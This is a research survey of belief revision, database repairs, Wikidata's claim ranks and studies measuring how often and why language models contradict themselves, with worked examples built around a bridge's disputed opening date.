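The theory of belief revision studies what a rational agent should give up when it learns something that conflicts with what it already believes. The standard version dates from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. Its guiding idea is to restore consistency while giving up as little as possible. If $K$ is what the agent believes and $p$ is the new information, the revised set of beliefs is

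$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

The operation $\div$ removes just enough from $K$ that the rest no longer implies that $p$ is false. The operation $+$ then adds $p$ and whatever follows from it.

Take an agent that believes three things: the bridge opened in 1932, it opened only once, and it crosses river R. The agent now learns that the bridge opened in 1934. The first two beliefs together imply that it did not, so one of them has to go, and there are two ways to give up as little as possible:

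- Give up 1932. The bridge opened only once, in 1934.
- Give up the belief that it opened only once. It opened in 1932 and again in 1934, perhaps after a flood.

The belief about the river isn't part of the conflict, so the agent keeps it either way. Logic gives no reason to prefer either option. The theory therefore assumes that the agent ranks its beliefs by how readily it would give them up, but it doesn't specify where the ranking should come from. If the options tie, the agent can keep only what they have in common, here that the bridge opened in 1934 and crosses river R.

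The standard theory always accepts new information. This suits an agent that has just seen the opening date carved on the bridge, but it is a poor policy for one that has just read an unreliable website. The theory also treats beliefs as one large set that includes all their consequences, and it doesn't record which beliefs depend on which. An agent could therefore drop the 1932 date but still believe in the toll it had inferred from that date, which reason maintenance would not allow.

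Wikidata's editors don't always make these choices the same way. Doğan and Patel-Schneider concluded that genes are physical and proposed to remove the abstract classification. For "biological sequence", which had a very similar conflict, they kept the abstract classification and removed the physical one, citing another database that classes such sequences as data. Editors may also drop the rule. Ferranti and colleagues attribute 73% of the disappearances of single-value violations between 2019 and 2023 to the deletion of the constraint.

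### Repairs and certain answers

Another option is to leave a conflict in place and be careful about what to conclude. In 1999 Marcelo Arenas, Leopoldo Bertossi and Jan Chomicki proposed a way to get reliable answers from a database whose contents break its rules. They defined a repair as a consistent version of the database that differs from the original as little as possible. An answer is certain if it holds in every repair, and computing certain answers doesn't change the database.

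For the bridge, the database $D$ contains three facts:

$$D = \{\text{opened 1932},\ \text{opened 1934},\ \text{crosses river R}\}$$

The rule is that a bridge has one opening year. If a repair may only delete facts, there are two repairs:

$$D_1 = \{\text{opened 1932},\ \text{crosses river R}\}$$

$$D_2 = \{\text{opened 1934},\ \text{crosses river R}\}$$

A set containing only the fact about the river would also obey the rule, but it isn't a repair, because it leaves out both years when leaving out one would have been enough.

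To answer a question, the program compares the repairs. In both, the bridge crosses river R, so that answer is certain. The opening year is 1932 in one and 1934 in the other, so neither year is certain. The conflicting years can still be useful. Both are before 1940, so the program can say with certainty that the bridge opened before then, which it could not do if a cautious editor had deleted both years.

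A certain answer is one that holds in every repair of the database, much as an idealised knowledge base answers "yes" only to what is true in every world it leaves open. A contradictory knowledge base leaves no worlds open, so it would answer "yes" to everything. But if a database's rules only forbid particular combinations of facts, it always has at least one repair, so a contradiction never makes every statement a certain answer.

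The number of repairs can be enormous. If thirty bridges each have two opening years on record, there are more than a billion repairs. Many questions can be answered without listing them all, but for others nobody has found a fast general method.

An answer is "certain" here only in the sense that it doesn't depend on how the conflict is resolved, so it can still be false. If the bridge opened in 1941, both recorded years are wrong, and so is the certain answer "before 1940". If the bridge crosses a different river, the method won't detect the error, because no other fact in the database conflicts with river R. The method also assumes that the rule is correct, but Wikidata's editors often decide that it isn't.

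Adding facts can repair a database, as well as deleting them. Wikidata has a rule that if one person's entry names a spouse, the spouse's entry should name that person in return. Shenoy and colleagues point out that when the return statement is missing, a program can't determine whether to add it or delete the first statement. Either change would satisfy the rule, but the right one depends on whether the two people are married.

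### How Wikidata keeps competing claims

Wikidata lets competing claims coexist and has no general mechanism for computing repairs. Editors can attach sources to each claim, as well as qualifiers such as a date or a remark that the claim is a hypothesis. Each claim also has a rank, which is "normal" by default and which editors can change to "preferred" or "deprecated" (Wikidata, *Help:Ranking*).

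The ranks determine what a simple query returns. If any values are preferred, it returns only those. Otherwise it returns all the normal ones. It never returns deprecated values, although they remain on the page and more detailed queries can find them. For a bridge with two opening years, this would work as follows:

1. One editor enters 1932 and cites the county register. Another enters 1934 and cites the newspaper. Both values are normal, so a simple query returns both.
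2. If the property has a single-value constraint, a program reports a violation.
3. An editor looks into it. If the register seems more reliable, the editor can mark 1932 as preferred and leave 1934 as normal. If the newspaper turns out to have made a mistake, the editor can mark 1934 as deprecated and add the reason.
4. A simple query now returns only 1932.

*On assessing weaker logical status claims in Wikidata cultural heritage records* gives examples of how Wikidata ranks claims. Scholars once attributed the painting *Madonna with the Blue Diadem* to Raphael. Wikidata still lists him at normal rank, but its preferred value is Gianfrancesco Penni. A date of 1504 for a print by Albrecht Dürer is deprecated, so simple queries leave it out. Keeping a rejected date instead of deleting it lets an editor who finds it in an old catalogue see that someone has already considered it.

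Wikidata editors record disputes unevenly. Shenoy and colleagues found about 10 million deprecated statements, most of them about stars, galaxies and other astronomical objects. Over the same period, editors permanently removed 76.5 million statements, though more than a quarter of these removals came from merging duplicate items. The study of cultural heritage records found that only 0.4% of the visual artworks in Wikidata have a disputed attribution on record, compared with 8.5% in a specialist collection of Dutch art. The study suggests that complicated procedures may explain the difference. Most paintings with a contested attribution therefore probably appear in Wikidata as if the attribution were settled.

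Editors give a preferred rank to the value they currently agree on or to the most recent one, and they can agree on something false. But anyone who doubts the bridge's date can see both years, check the sources and change the ranks.

### What a language model lacks

All these methods need a separate entry for each statement. Belnap's computer attaches its two records to a particular statement, and a repair deletes a particular fact. A language model's weights contain no separate entry for the bridge that someone could look up or mark as disputed.

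Reason maintenance and Wikidata's ranks also need recorded sources. Training a language model doesn't normally leave a record of which document supports which answer. If the newspaper later corrects its 1934 date, nothing in the weights connects the model's answer to the original article. Warnings about contradictions can disappear even before training. *WikiContradict* found about 1,200 articles that Wikipedia's editors had tagged as containing contradictions, and Bayer quotes its observation that people who prepare Wikipedia's text for training typically remove such tags. A model may therefore learn from both sides of a conflict without the tag that marks it.

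Finally, it has to be possible to delete one claim without affecting the others. A Wikidata editor can remove 1934 without changing the data about the river, but a developer who wants a model to stop giving 1934 as an answer has to change weights that also help to produce its other answers.

Documents in a model's context, by contrast, are separate texts, often with named sources, and an operator can remove the newspaper article before the model answers. Removing it does not change whatever the weights already contain about 1934.

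## How often, and in what ways, do language models contradict themselves?

Researchers look for contradictions in a language model by asking it questions and comparing the answers, because it has no equivalent of Wikidata's entries, which can be checked against rules. The rate they find depends heavily on what they ask and what they count as a contradiction, and published rates range from zero to over 70%.

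### Counting agreement

The simplest measure is pairwise agreement. A tester collects several answers to one question, compares each answer with every other, and works out what share of the pairs match. If there are $n$ answers in all, and $n_k$ of them give answer $k$, then

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\sum_k n_k(n_k - 1)}{n(n - 1)}$$

In the bridge example, ten answers make 45 pairs. The seven answers of 1932 form 21 matching pairs and the three answers of 1934 form 3, so 24 of the 45 pairs agree, or 53%. That is low, since ten answers split evenly between two years would still agree in 44% of pairs. One different answer among ten is enough to lower agreement from 100% to 80%.

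The model's agreement score is 53% whichever year the bridge opened, but its accuracy is 70% if the bridge opened in 1932, 30% if it opened in 1934 and zero if it opened in 1941. This is why researchers report accuracy and consistency separately.

The two scores are linked, however, because correct answers to a question with one right answer all match. A model that is right 90% of the time must therefore agree with itself in at least 80% of pairs of answers, and a rise in consistency may only reflect a rise in accuracy. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, tested new ways of prompting models in several languages and found that consistency improved by more than the gain in accuracy could explain. Accuracy can also improve without a matching gain in consistency. von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, compared ways of training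 models on facts in 12 languages and found that the method that most improved accuracy on similar questions was not the one that most improved consistency.

Counting matching answers measures consistency only when the questions have the same meaning. In a negation test, a consistent model has to change its answer when the claim is negated. In an implication test, the tester counts the cases in which the model accepts one claim but denies another that follows from it.

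### Language models as knowledge bases

*On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) credits Fabio Petroni and colleagues with first proposing, in 2019, that language models could serve as knowledge bases. They took facts from databases, such as where someone was born, wrote them as sentences with a blank, and checked whether a model filled the blank correctly. This tested recall, not whether a model's answers were consistent with each other. In 2020 Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze added negations to such sentences and found that the models of the time hardly distinguished "Birds can" from "Birds cannot", completing both with "fly". A year later Yanai Elazar and colleagues reworded the sentences, counted how often pairs of rewordings got the same answer, and found that consistency was poor.

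Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2024), in *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?*, argued that requiring consistency everywhere is too rigid. They want a model to be consistent when it is right and inconsistent when it is wrong. A user who asks for a date twice and gets two different wrong answers can tell that at least one of them is wrong.

To measure this, they took a model's answer $r$ to a question $q$ and had another model write plausible wrong alternatives. They then put the question again in 20 multiple-choice versions, each offering $r$, three alternatives and "unsure". If $R_i$ is the model's choice in version $i$, and $[R_i = r]$ is 1 when it matches the original answer and 0 otherwise, the consistency score is

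$$\text{Cons}(q, r) = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} [R_i = r]$$

A model that first said 1932 and then chose 1932 in 14 of the 20 versions would score 0.7. For facts that a model should have met in training, they combined consistency with accuracy:

$$\text{NCCR} = \text{CR} \times C_{\text{correct}} - \text{WR} \times C_{\text{wrong}}$$

CR and WR are the shares of right and wrong answers, and the two $C$ terms are the average consistency scores of each group. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right, gets 30% wrong and declines to answer the rest. If its average consistency is 0.9 for right answers and 0.5 for wrong ones, it scores 0.54 − 0.15 = 0.39. If its wrong answers became as consistent as its right ones, the score would fall to 0.54 − 0.27 = 0.27, even though the model would still get as many questions right.

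Among 26 models, the larger ones were more consistent even when they were wrong. Each model tended to be more consistent on its right answers than on its wrong ones, so consistency was some evidence that a given model's answer was right. But the models that were most consistent when right also tended to be most consistent when wrong, with a correlation of 0.81 when the prompt contained no examples, so a high consistency score is a poor reason to trust one model over another.

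### Rewording the question

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4.1 and six sizes of Qwen 3, on reworded questions about facts and mathematics. They turned off random sampling and used two automatic checks to discard rewordings that changed the meaning. People then reviewed about 1,250 pairs of questions and agreed that the two questions meant exactly the same thing in 92–98% of the pairs.

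On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 got 38.3% right in the original wording, and 38.4% when scored by its most common result across all the wordings of each question. The two methods gave different results on 14% of the questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out. On 30% of the questions, at least two wordings led to different results.

On the factual questions, the researchers graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted and measured how often the grades differed, which is not quite how often the models contradicted themselves. This method misses the contradiction between two different wrong dates, and it counts a date and an "I don't know" as disagreement even though they don't contradict each other. The smallest model in the Qwen 3 family got nothing right on SimpleQA, and its grades varied on only 8% of questions, compared with 35% for the largest.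 The small model could have given a different wrong answer every time without its grades varying.

The mathematics results are easier to interpret, because a right and a wrong answer to the same problem cannot both be true. Given different wordings of the same problem, GPT-4.1 gave both right and wrong answers to 15% of the school-level word problems in one set and 8% of the harder problems in another. Some of these cases may be due to rewordings that changed the problem. Each problem has several rewordings, so even if only a few per cent of them are faulty, a fair number of problems will include one.

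### Negation and implication

The newest negation results come from *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (October 2026), which inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions from six existing test sets and looked at cases where the model had answered the original question correctly. A model that names Madrid as the capital of Spain should not also answer "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. Across eight models, the rate ranged from 37% to 71%.

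The six open models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident of it. This is surprising, because knowing the answer should help a model exclude it. The researchers examined the internals of four of these models and found that the negation weakens the components that retrieve "Madrid" and strengthens others that promote a stock alternative such as "Paris". If the negation doesn't weaken the first group enough, the model still answers "Madrid".

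The two answers contradict each other if taken literally, but they look more like a misreading of the question than a belief that Madrid both is and isn't the capital. People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model might assume the user meant to ask the ordinary question. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy on the same content also differed dramatically depending on whether a prefix or the word "not" expressed the negation. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (Seo, Moon and Lim, 2025) added negations to tests of whether models can spot fabricated claims, and found that the models' judgements were often logically inconsistent.

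Logic puzzles are a cleaner test because the question contains everything the model needs, so a contradiction cannot come from ignorance of the facts or from learning new ones. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* used 350 puzzles, each in an original version and four rewritten ones. In one puzzle, the model is told that if it is raining the ground is wet, and that it is raining, and must answer whether the ground is wet. One rewritten version begins with the logically equivalent "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". In another, the question is whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet. The models were tested in April 2026. In the table, the last column is the difference between the other two.

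| Model | Original right | All five versions right | Original right, another wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 38.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% | 6.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% | 7.5% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 1.7% |

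*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* uses the middle column to measure consistency, but a model that got all five versions wrong in the same way would also fail that measure. The last column gives the minimum rate of contradiction, because it leaves out puzzles where the original answer was wrong but another was right. For GPT-5.4 with high reasoning, the true rate could be anywhere from 6.3% to 13.4%, so it is unclear whether reasoning made that model more consistent. Reasoning clearly helped GPT-5.4-mini.

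Most of the problems came from logical changes. When a question was put into the passive voice, every model got both answers right at least 94% of the time, but GPT-5.4-mini did so only 72% of the time on versions like the one that starts with dry ground. Reasoning also introduced a new kind of error. On 50 puzzles about "all" and "some", GPT-5.4 with high reasoning answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions and was wrong every time. Without reasoning, it did so only five times. In a puzzle, "cannot be determined" is a claim about what the premises imply, so it contradicts "yes" in a way that "I don't know" does not.

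*Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) applies an implication test to medicine. Reviewers of clinical trials judge the risk of bias by answering short questions and applying a rule that turns the answers into a verdict. The test compares a model's direct verdict with the one its own short answers imply. In one of five areas of bias, GPT 5.1's direct verdict was wrong and the implied one right in 196 cases, while the reverse was true in 91. In the other four areas, the direct verdict was right more often than the implied one, in one of them by 384 cases to 11.

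In all these cases the model's short answers implied a verdict it didn't give, but this is a contradiction only if the model accepts the rule. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) points out that one statement may imply another only when combined with background knowledge. "The bridge opened in 1932" implies "It opened before 1933" by arithmetic alone, but to conclude that the bridge charges a toll, you also need the rule that all the older bridges in the county charge one. A tester who assumes that rule may see a contradiction where the model has just never learned about the tolls.

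### Changing the language

Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, asked eight open models to judge 1,500 claims true or false in eight languages. Of the claims the models judged correctly in English, they judged 15.7% wrongly in other languages. Because there were only two possible verdicts, each of these errors contradicts the model's English verdict, provided the translation is faithful. The figure leaves out claims that a model judged wrongly in English but correctly in another language. The models have 3 to 70 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the largest commercial systems.

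The worst case was a small Llama model in Arabic. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.857 in English and 0.523 in Arabic. A probe, a small classifier trained to pick out true claims from the model's internal activations, scored 0.871 on the same Arabic claims. The activations therefore contained information about which claims were true that the model's answers didn't reflect. Across all eight models, a little under half of the gap between English and the other languages came from failures of this kind, and the rest came from weaker information inside the model.

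Diskind and colleagues tested models including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, and found that having a model reason in the language of the question raised its accuracy on widely documented facts by 7 points. Having it first consider where the fact came from, and then choose a language to reason in, raised accuracy by 16 points. Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, found that consistency between languages varies with their family and script. According to *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, models rarely give consistent answers when they fail to match the names for a person or place across languages.

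A single conflict between a model's answers in two languages is weak evidence that language caused it. Even if the model in the bridge example had the same 70–30 split between 1932 and 1934 in both English and French, its two answers would still differ 42% of the time. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) accounts for this by drawing ten answers in each language at each of two temperatures and comparing their distributions. The four open models it tested were still systematically unstable across languages.

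### Changes during a conversation

Geng and colleagues report that after ten rounds of debate, GPT-5 switched its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. The debates covered 30 safety-related requests and 30 moral dilemmas, each with two possible positions, and were run three times against models from other families. When GPT-5 gave its view as a number from 0 to 100 instead, it moved an average of 29 points away from its original position. The safety requests were ones that one model had accepted and another had refused, so the study started with questions on which models already disagreed.

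The 27.2% figure for Grok 4 counts how often it changed sides on 51 political statements, about subjects such as gun control and abortion, after reading up to 80,000 words of political writing. The abstract describes this as text from the opposing position, but half of the material was conservative and half progressive, and the figure appears to cover both. Grok 4's answers shifted by a net 2.2 points to the right after conservative texts and 15.2 points to the left after progressive ones. Both shifts are well below 27.2 points, so many of the changes must have cancelled out, which one wouldn't expect if the texts were simply persuading the model.

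Some of the changes may have had little to do with the reading, since a model can also change its answer when asked the same question twice. Researchers need to compare results like these with how often answers change when the question is only repeated.

Other changes may be reasonable updates rather than contradictions, especially on moral and political questions. One way to check is to remove the evidence and see whether the change disappears. Geng and colleagues blanked out up to 200 of the sentences closest in meaning to the survey topics, but this did not consistently reduce the changes. They suggest that the general slant of a long text matters more than the facts in it, though they concede that closeness in meaning is a rough guide to relevance.

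In a game of twenty questions, a model's secret target can change without any sign in the conversation. Luo and colleagues had the model pick from ten numbered targets and, after each turn, asked it in a separate copy of the conversation which one it had picked. GPT-4o's reply changed in 43% of turns when the targets were numbers and 23% when they were entities such as animals. It changed at least once in every game, but a second model that checked GPT-4o's yes-or-no answers for contradictions found none. DeepSeek-V3.1 contradicted itself in 81% of the number games, and in 29% when it reasoned first.

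The drift is easier to understand given that the context contains the questions and answers but not the secret target, so the model's choice isn't recorded anywhere. Luo and colleagues found that models kept to their target when the context included it. The replies in the copied conversations contradict each other, since "I picked number 3" and "I picked number 7" can't both be true of one game. But a person playing sees only the original conversation, where the answers may all be consistent.

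Drift and contradiction also respond to different training. In the number game, one kind of fine-tuning cut drift in a smaller Qwen model from 37% to 14% of turns, but the model still contradicted itself in every game. Another kind reduced contradictions to 14% of games but left drift at 32% of turns.

### Larger and newer models

In the MASK benchmark, Ren and colleagues ask a model a neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no facts, add two indirect questions. The model passes if it gives a clear answer each time and the answers are consistent. Larger models pass more often. This may be partly because they have learned more facts, since accuracy on the same benchmark rose steeply with the computing power used in training. Some failures are also non-committal answers rather than contradictions. Three repetitions are not a hard test, since even the bridge model would give the same year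 all three times in 37% of attempts.

Language models contradict themselves much less often than they used to when a mathematics problem is reworded. Faghih and colleagues found that the smallest Qwen 3 model gave both right and wrong answers to different wordings of 48% of the school-level problems, compared with 16% for the largest. Reasoning reduced these contradictions too, but didn't eliminate them. Ahmad and colleagues also found the widest gap between languages in the smallest models they tested.

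Models' handling of negation has improved more slowly. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* describes a 2023 study of GPT-3 and similar models, which found that larger models were no better at noticing a negation, and sometimes worse, unless they had been through instruction training. Size does seem to help now. In the October 2026 study, Google's open Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights repeated their answers in 61%, 53% and 37% of cases, respectively. But the largest Gemma model repeated its answers less often than either GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5, so newer commercial models are not necessarily better at this.

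*ConsistencyAI* (2025), which compares the facts that models give to people from different demographic groups, found that larger or newer models were not reliably more consistent. Grok-4, Grok-3 and GPT-5 were the most consistent, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored below the older and smaller Claude Haiku 3.5. A low score does not necessarily mean that a model contradicted itself, because it may give different people different true facts.

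More capable models don't clearly change position less often during a debate either. GPT-5 changed sides more than twice as often as GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from the same company. A more capable model may be better at recognising a good argument, or it may simply be easier to persuade, and we can't determine which by counting changed answers.

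## Does a contradiction show that the model does not know, or that it is mistaken?

When a model contradicts itself, at least one of its statements must be false. Contradictions are therefore an easy way to find falsehoods, since people can spot them without knowing the facts. It is harder to tell what went wrong. The model may be guessing because it doesn't know the answer, or it may hold a false belief. It may also have the right answer stored in its weights but fail to give it, which is neither ignorance nor a false belief.

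### What follows from logic alone

Exactly one of a statement $p$ and its negation $\neg p$ is false. Suppose a tester asks a model separately about each statement in 100 such pairs, and the model affirms both statements in 20 of them. Each of those 20 pairs contains one false answer, so at least 20 of the model's 200 answers are false.

The other 80 pairs may contain more. Suppose that in each of them the model affirms one side and denies the other, so that its two answers are either both right or both wrong. If they are both wrong in $w$ pairs, the number of false answers is

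$$F = 20 + 2w, \qquad 0 \le w \le 80$$

The contradictions therefore tell the tester only that somewhere between 10% and 90% of the answers are false.

A similar bound applies to repeated questions that have only one right answer. If a model answers $n$ times and gives its most common answer $m$ times, at least $n - m$ of the answers are false. At least three of the ten bridge answers are therefore false. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's own birthday and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Even someone who doesn't know his birthday can tell that at least two of these are false. All three are false, because his birthday is in the autumn.

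A contradiction does not show that the model believes anything false. A quiz contestant who says a bridge was built in 1932 and then, given a second try, says 1934 has said at least one false thing, but she may have no belief about the date.

### The case for ignorance

*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* concludes that a model that gives incompatible answers to the same factual question lacks the knowledge to answer it and has no stable belief behind what it says.

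Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a measurement. They call a claim a "confabulation" if it is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it depends on irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. In their example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes gives G12D. Their method has three steps:

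1. Put the same question to the model several times, usually ten, at a temperature of 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model judges. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go in one group.
3. Compute how evenly the answers are spread over the groups.

In the simplest version, $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, and the semantic entropy is

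$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

For the bridge, with seven answers of 1932 and three of 1934, this gives

$$-(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.3 \ln 0.3) \approx 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61$$

The formula uses natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat. Ten identical answers would score 0, an even split between two years 0.69, and ten different years 2.30.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of question sets and open models such as Llama 2. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen right answer as more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that counts every different wording as a different answer.

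This is good evidence that unstable answers are often wrong. It is weaker evidence that the model doesn't know, because the researchers compared the answers with the facts and had no separate measure of what the models knew. Entropy can also be high because answers differ in detail. One model gave the launch date of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service as both "in 1998" and "on 1 October 1998", and the method flagged this harmless difference as a confabulation. Entropy also depends on the temperature. If the bridge model's true split is 70–30, its entropy falls to about 0.43 at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to 0.67 at 2, although nothing stored in the model has changed.

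If unstable answers are guesses, we also need to explain why a model would guess when it could say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess for the same reason that students do in exams. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer scores one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. A model with a probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ on average by guessing and zero by declining, so it should always guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. Training on people's preferences may also encourage guessing, since human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

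They propose to change the grading by stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and taking off $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $t$. Suppose that the bridge opened in 1932 and that the model has a 70% chance of being right if it says so. With a threshold of 0.5 a wrong answer costs one point, and answering earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. With a threshold of 0.75 a wrong answer costs three points (the paper says two, which looks like a slip), and answering earns 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. The model would then do better to decline.

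Grading explains why guessing survives the later stages of training. Kalai and colleagues trace its origin to the first stage, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts, and birthdays are a good example. Statisticians estimate how much they have not yet seen from the share of things they have seen exactly once. Kalai and colleagues apply this to training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, they expect a model fresh from this stage to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays, even if the data contain no mistakes. In their idealised setting, the error rate satisfies

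$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

with a probability of at least 99%. Here sr is the share of facts that appear once, $E$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and $N$ is the number of training examples. For birthdays $E$ is 364, so the second term is about half a percentage point. The third term is also about half a point when $N$ is a billion. The last, $\delta$, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the real frequencies, and the first stage of training tends to make it small.

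*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a more pessimistic argument, a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must produce false output on some input. Kalai and colleagues reply to arguments of this kind that a program could avoid false output by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and saying "I don't know" to everything else.

Their argument about grading explains why a model answers, but not why its answers vary. Always giving the most probable answer would earn the best score. If the bridge model said 1932 every time, it would be right 70% of the time. By answering 1932 and 1934 in proportion to their probabilities, it is right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Right-or-wrong grading therefore rewards stable guesses over unstable ones, and training for such tests could hide a model's ignorance by making its guesses consistent. Kalai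 and colleagues reproduce measurements by OpenAI that fit this worry. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched how often it was right before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards.

The birthday question is a very clear case of ignorance. DeepSeek-V3 had been told to reply only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. But unstable answers don't always mean that a fact is missing. When asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, even though the question contained all the information it needed. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company that reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and counted one.

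### What an inconsistent model can be said to know

Whether unstable answers amount to ignorance depends partly on what knowledge requires. Fierro and colleagues illustrate their five philosophical definitions of knowledge with a small open model, Llama 3 8B, and the claim that platypuses are mammals. The model's answers included that platypuses are mammals and have hair or fur, but also that mammals don't lay eggs and platypuses do, which implies that platypuses are not mammals. Whether such answers count as knowledge that platypuses are mammals depends on the definition.

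| Knowledge is | Does the contradiction rule it out? |
|---|---|
| True belief that fits the believer's other beliefs | Yes. The model must believe everything that follows from the claim and nothing that implies its negation. |
| Justified true belief | No. Llama 3 gave a sound step-by-step explanation of why platypuses are mammals, so it passed. |
| A basic state that nothing simpler can define | No. On the crudest reading, a model knows whatever it states, including both sides of a contradiction. |
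| True belief reached by aiming at the truth | Not by itself. It depends on why the model gave the true answer, and nobody has an agreed test for that. |
| Belief that leads to correct predictions on relevant matters | Only if it leads to enough wrong predictions. Llama 3 passed, because most mammals don't lay eggs. |

The definition in the top row links contradiction to ignorance most clearly, but it requires a believer to accept everything that follows from a claim, and no person has such logical omniscience. Also, a zoologist who has no doubt that platypuses lay eggs might still answer "no" to "Do mammals lay eggs?", meaning that mammals generally don't.

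Fierro and colleagues reach the platypus verdict by joining two of the model's answers into one belief, that platypuses lay eggs and mammals do not. If we may join answers in this way, a model that says both that the bridge opened in 1932 and that it did not believes "$p$ and $\neg p$". In classical logic this implies the negation of every claim, so the model would know nothing. A useful definition has to keep one contradiction from affecting every other claim, as Levesque's logic does for explicit belief.

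Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Of the philosophers, 49% disagreed with defining knowledge as true belief, while 52% of the computer scientists agreed. The survey didn't mention the requirement to believe everything that follows, so respondents weren't judging the demanding version. The definition that mentions aiming at the truth had the most support overall, from 62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists. When asked whether current language models know anything, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of the computer scientists said no and 34% said yes.

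### The case for error

If a model reliably answers a question correctly in other conditions, a wrong answer is hard to explain as a guess. The Java Trench case, in which Mistral 7B placed the trench in the Pacific when told to be factual, is one of many such answers. Simhi and colleagues took questions that three small models had answered correctly in all six attempts and asked them again with altered prompts. Some prompts asked for accuracy, some imitated a particular kind of person, and one described two students who only needed to pass a test. The harshest began with three other questions, each with a wrong answer. Between 4% and 24% of the answers were wrong, depending on the model, question set and prompt.

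They then began each prompt with an instruction to be factual and precise, whatever the problems in the text. This corrected 9–51% of the wrong answers to questions that a model had earlier got right in all six attempts, but only 0.8–3.2% where all six attempts had been wrong. The difference is strong evidence that the two groups of wrong answers have different causes, since the instruction can't supply a fact that the weights don't contain. It doesn't show that the instruction made the models more careful. A very similar instruction had led a model to wrongly place the Java Trench in the Pacific, and other wordings of the correction worked equally well, so perhaps almost any further change to the prompt would have made some answers correct again.

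In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) checked the distinction by changing the models' activations instead of their prompts. They calculated the average difference between a model's activations when it was right and when it was wrong, and added this difference to its activations as it answered a question. This adds no outside facts about the question. The change corrected 13–21% of the wrong answers where the model had shown that it knew the right one, and about 5–7% where it had not.

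Even under prompts that people rated as neutral, or that asked only for accuracy, these models gave wrong answers to 4–12% of the questions they supposedly knew. Across the measures of certainty used, 9–43% of the wrong answers to these questions under the neutral prompts came with high certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, found the same effect when a prompt imitated a child asking for help with a school project. Models trained to follow instructions were more certain of their wrong answers than the base models they came from. About 20% of these wrong answers from the base version of Mistral had a certainty of at least 0.5, while about 20% of those from the instruction-trained version had a certainty of at least 0.9.

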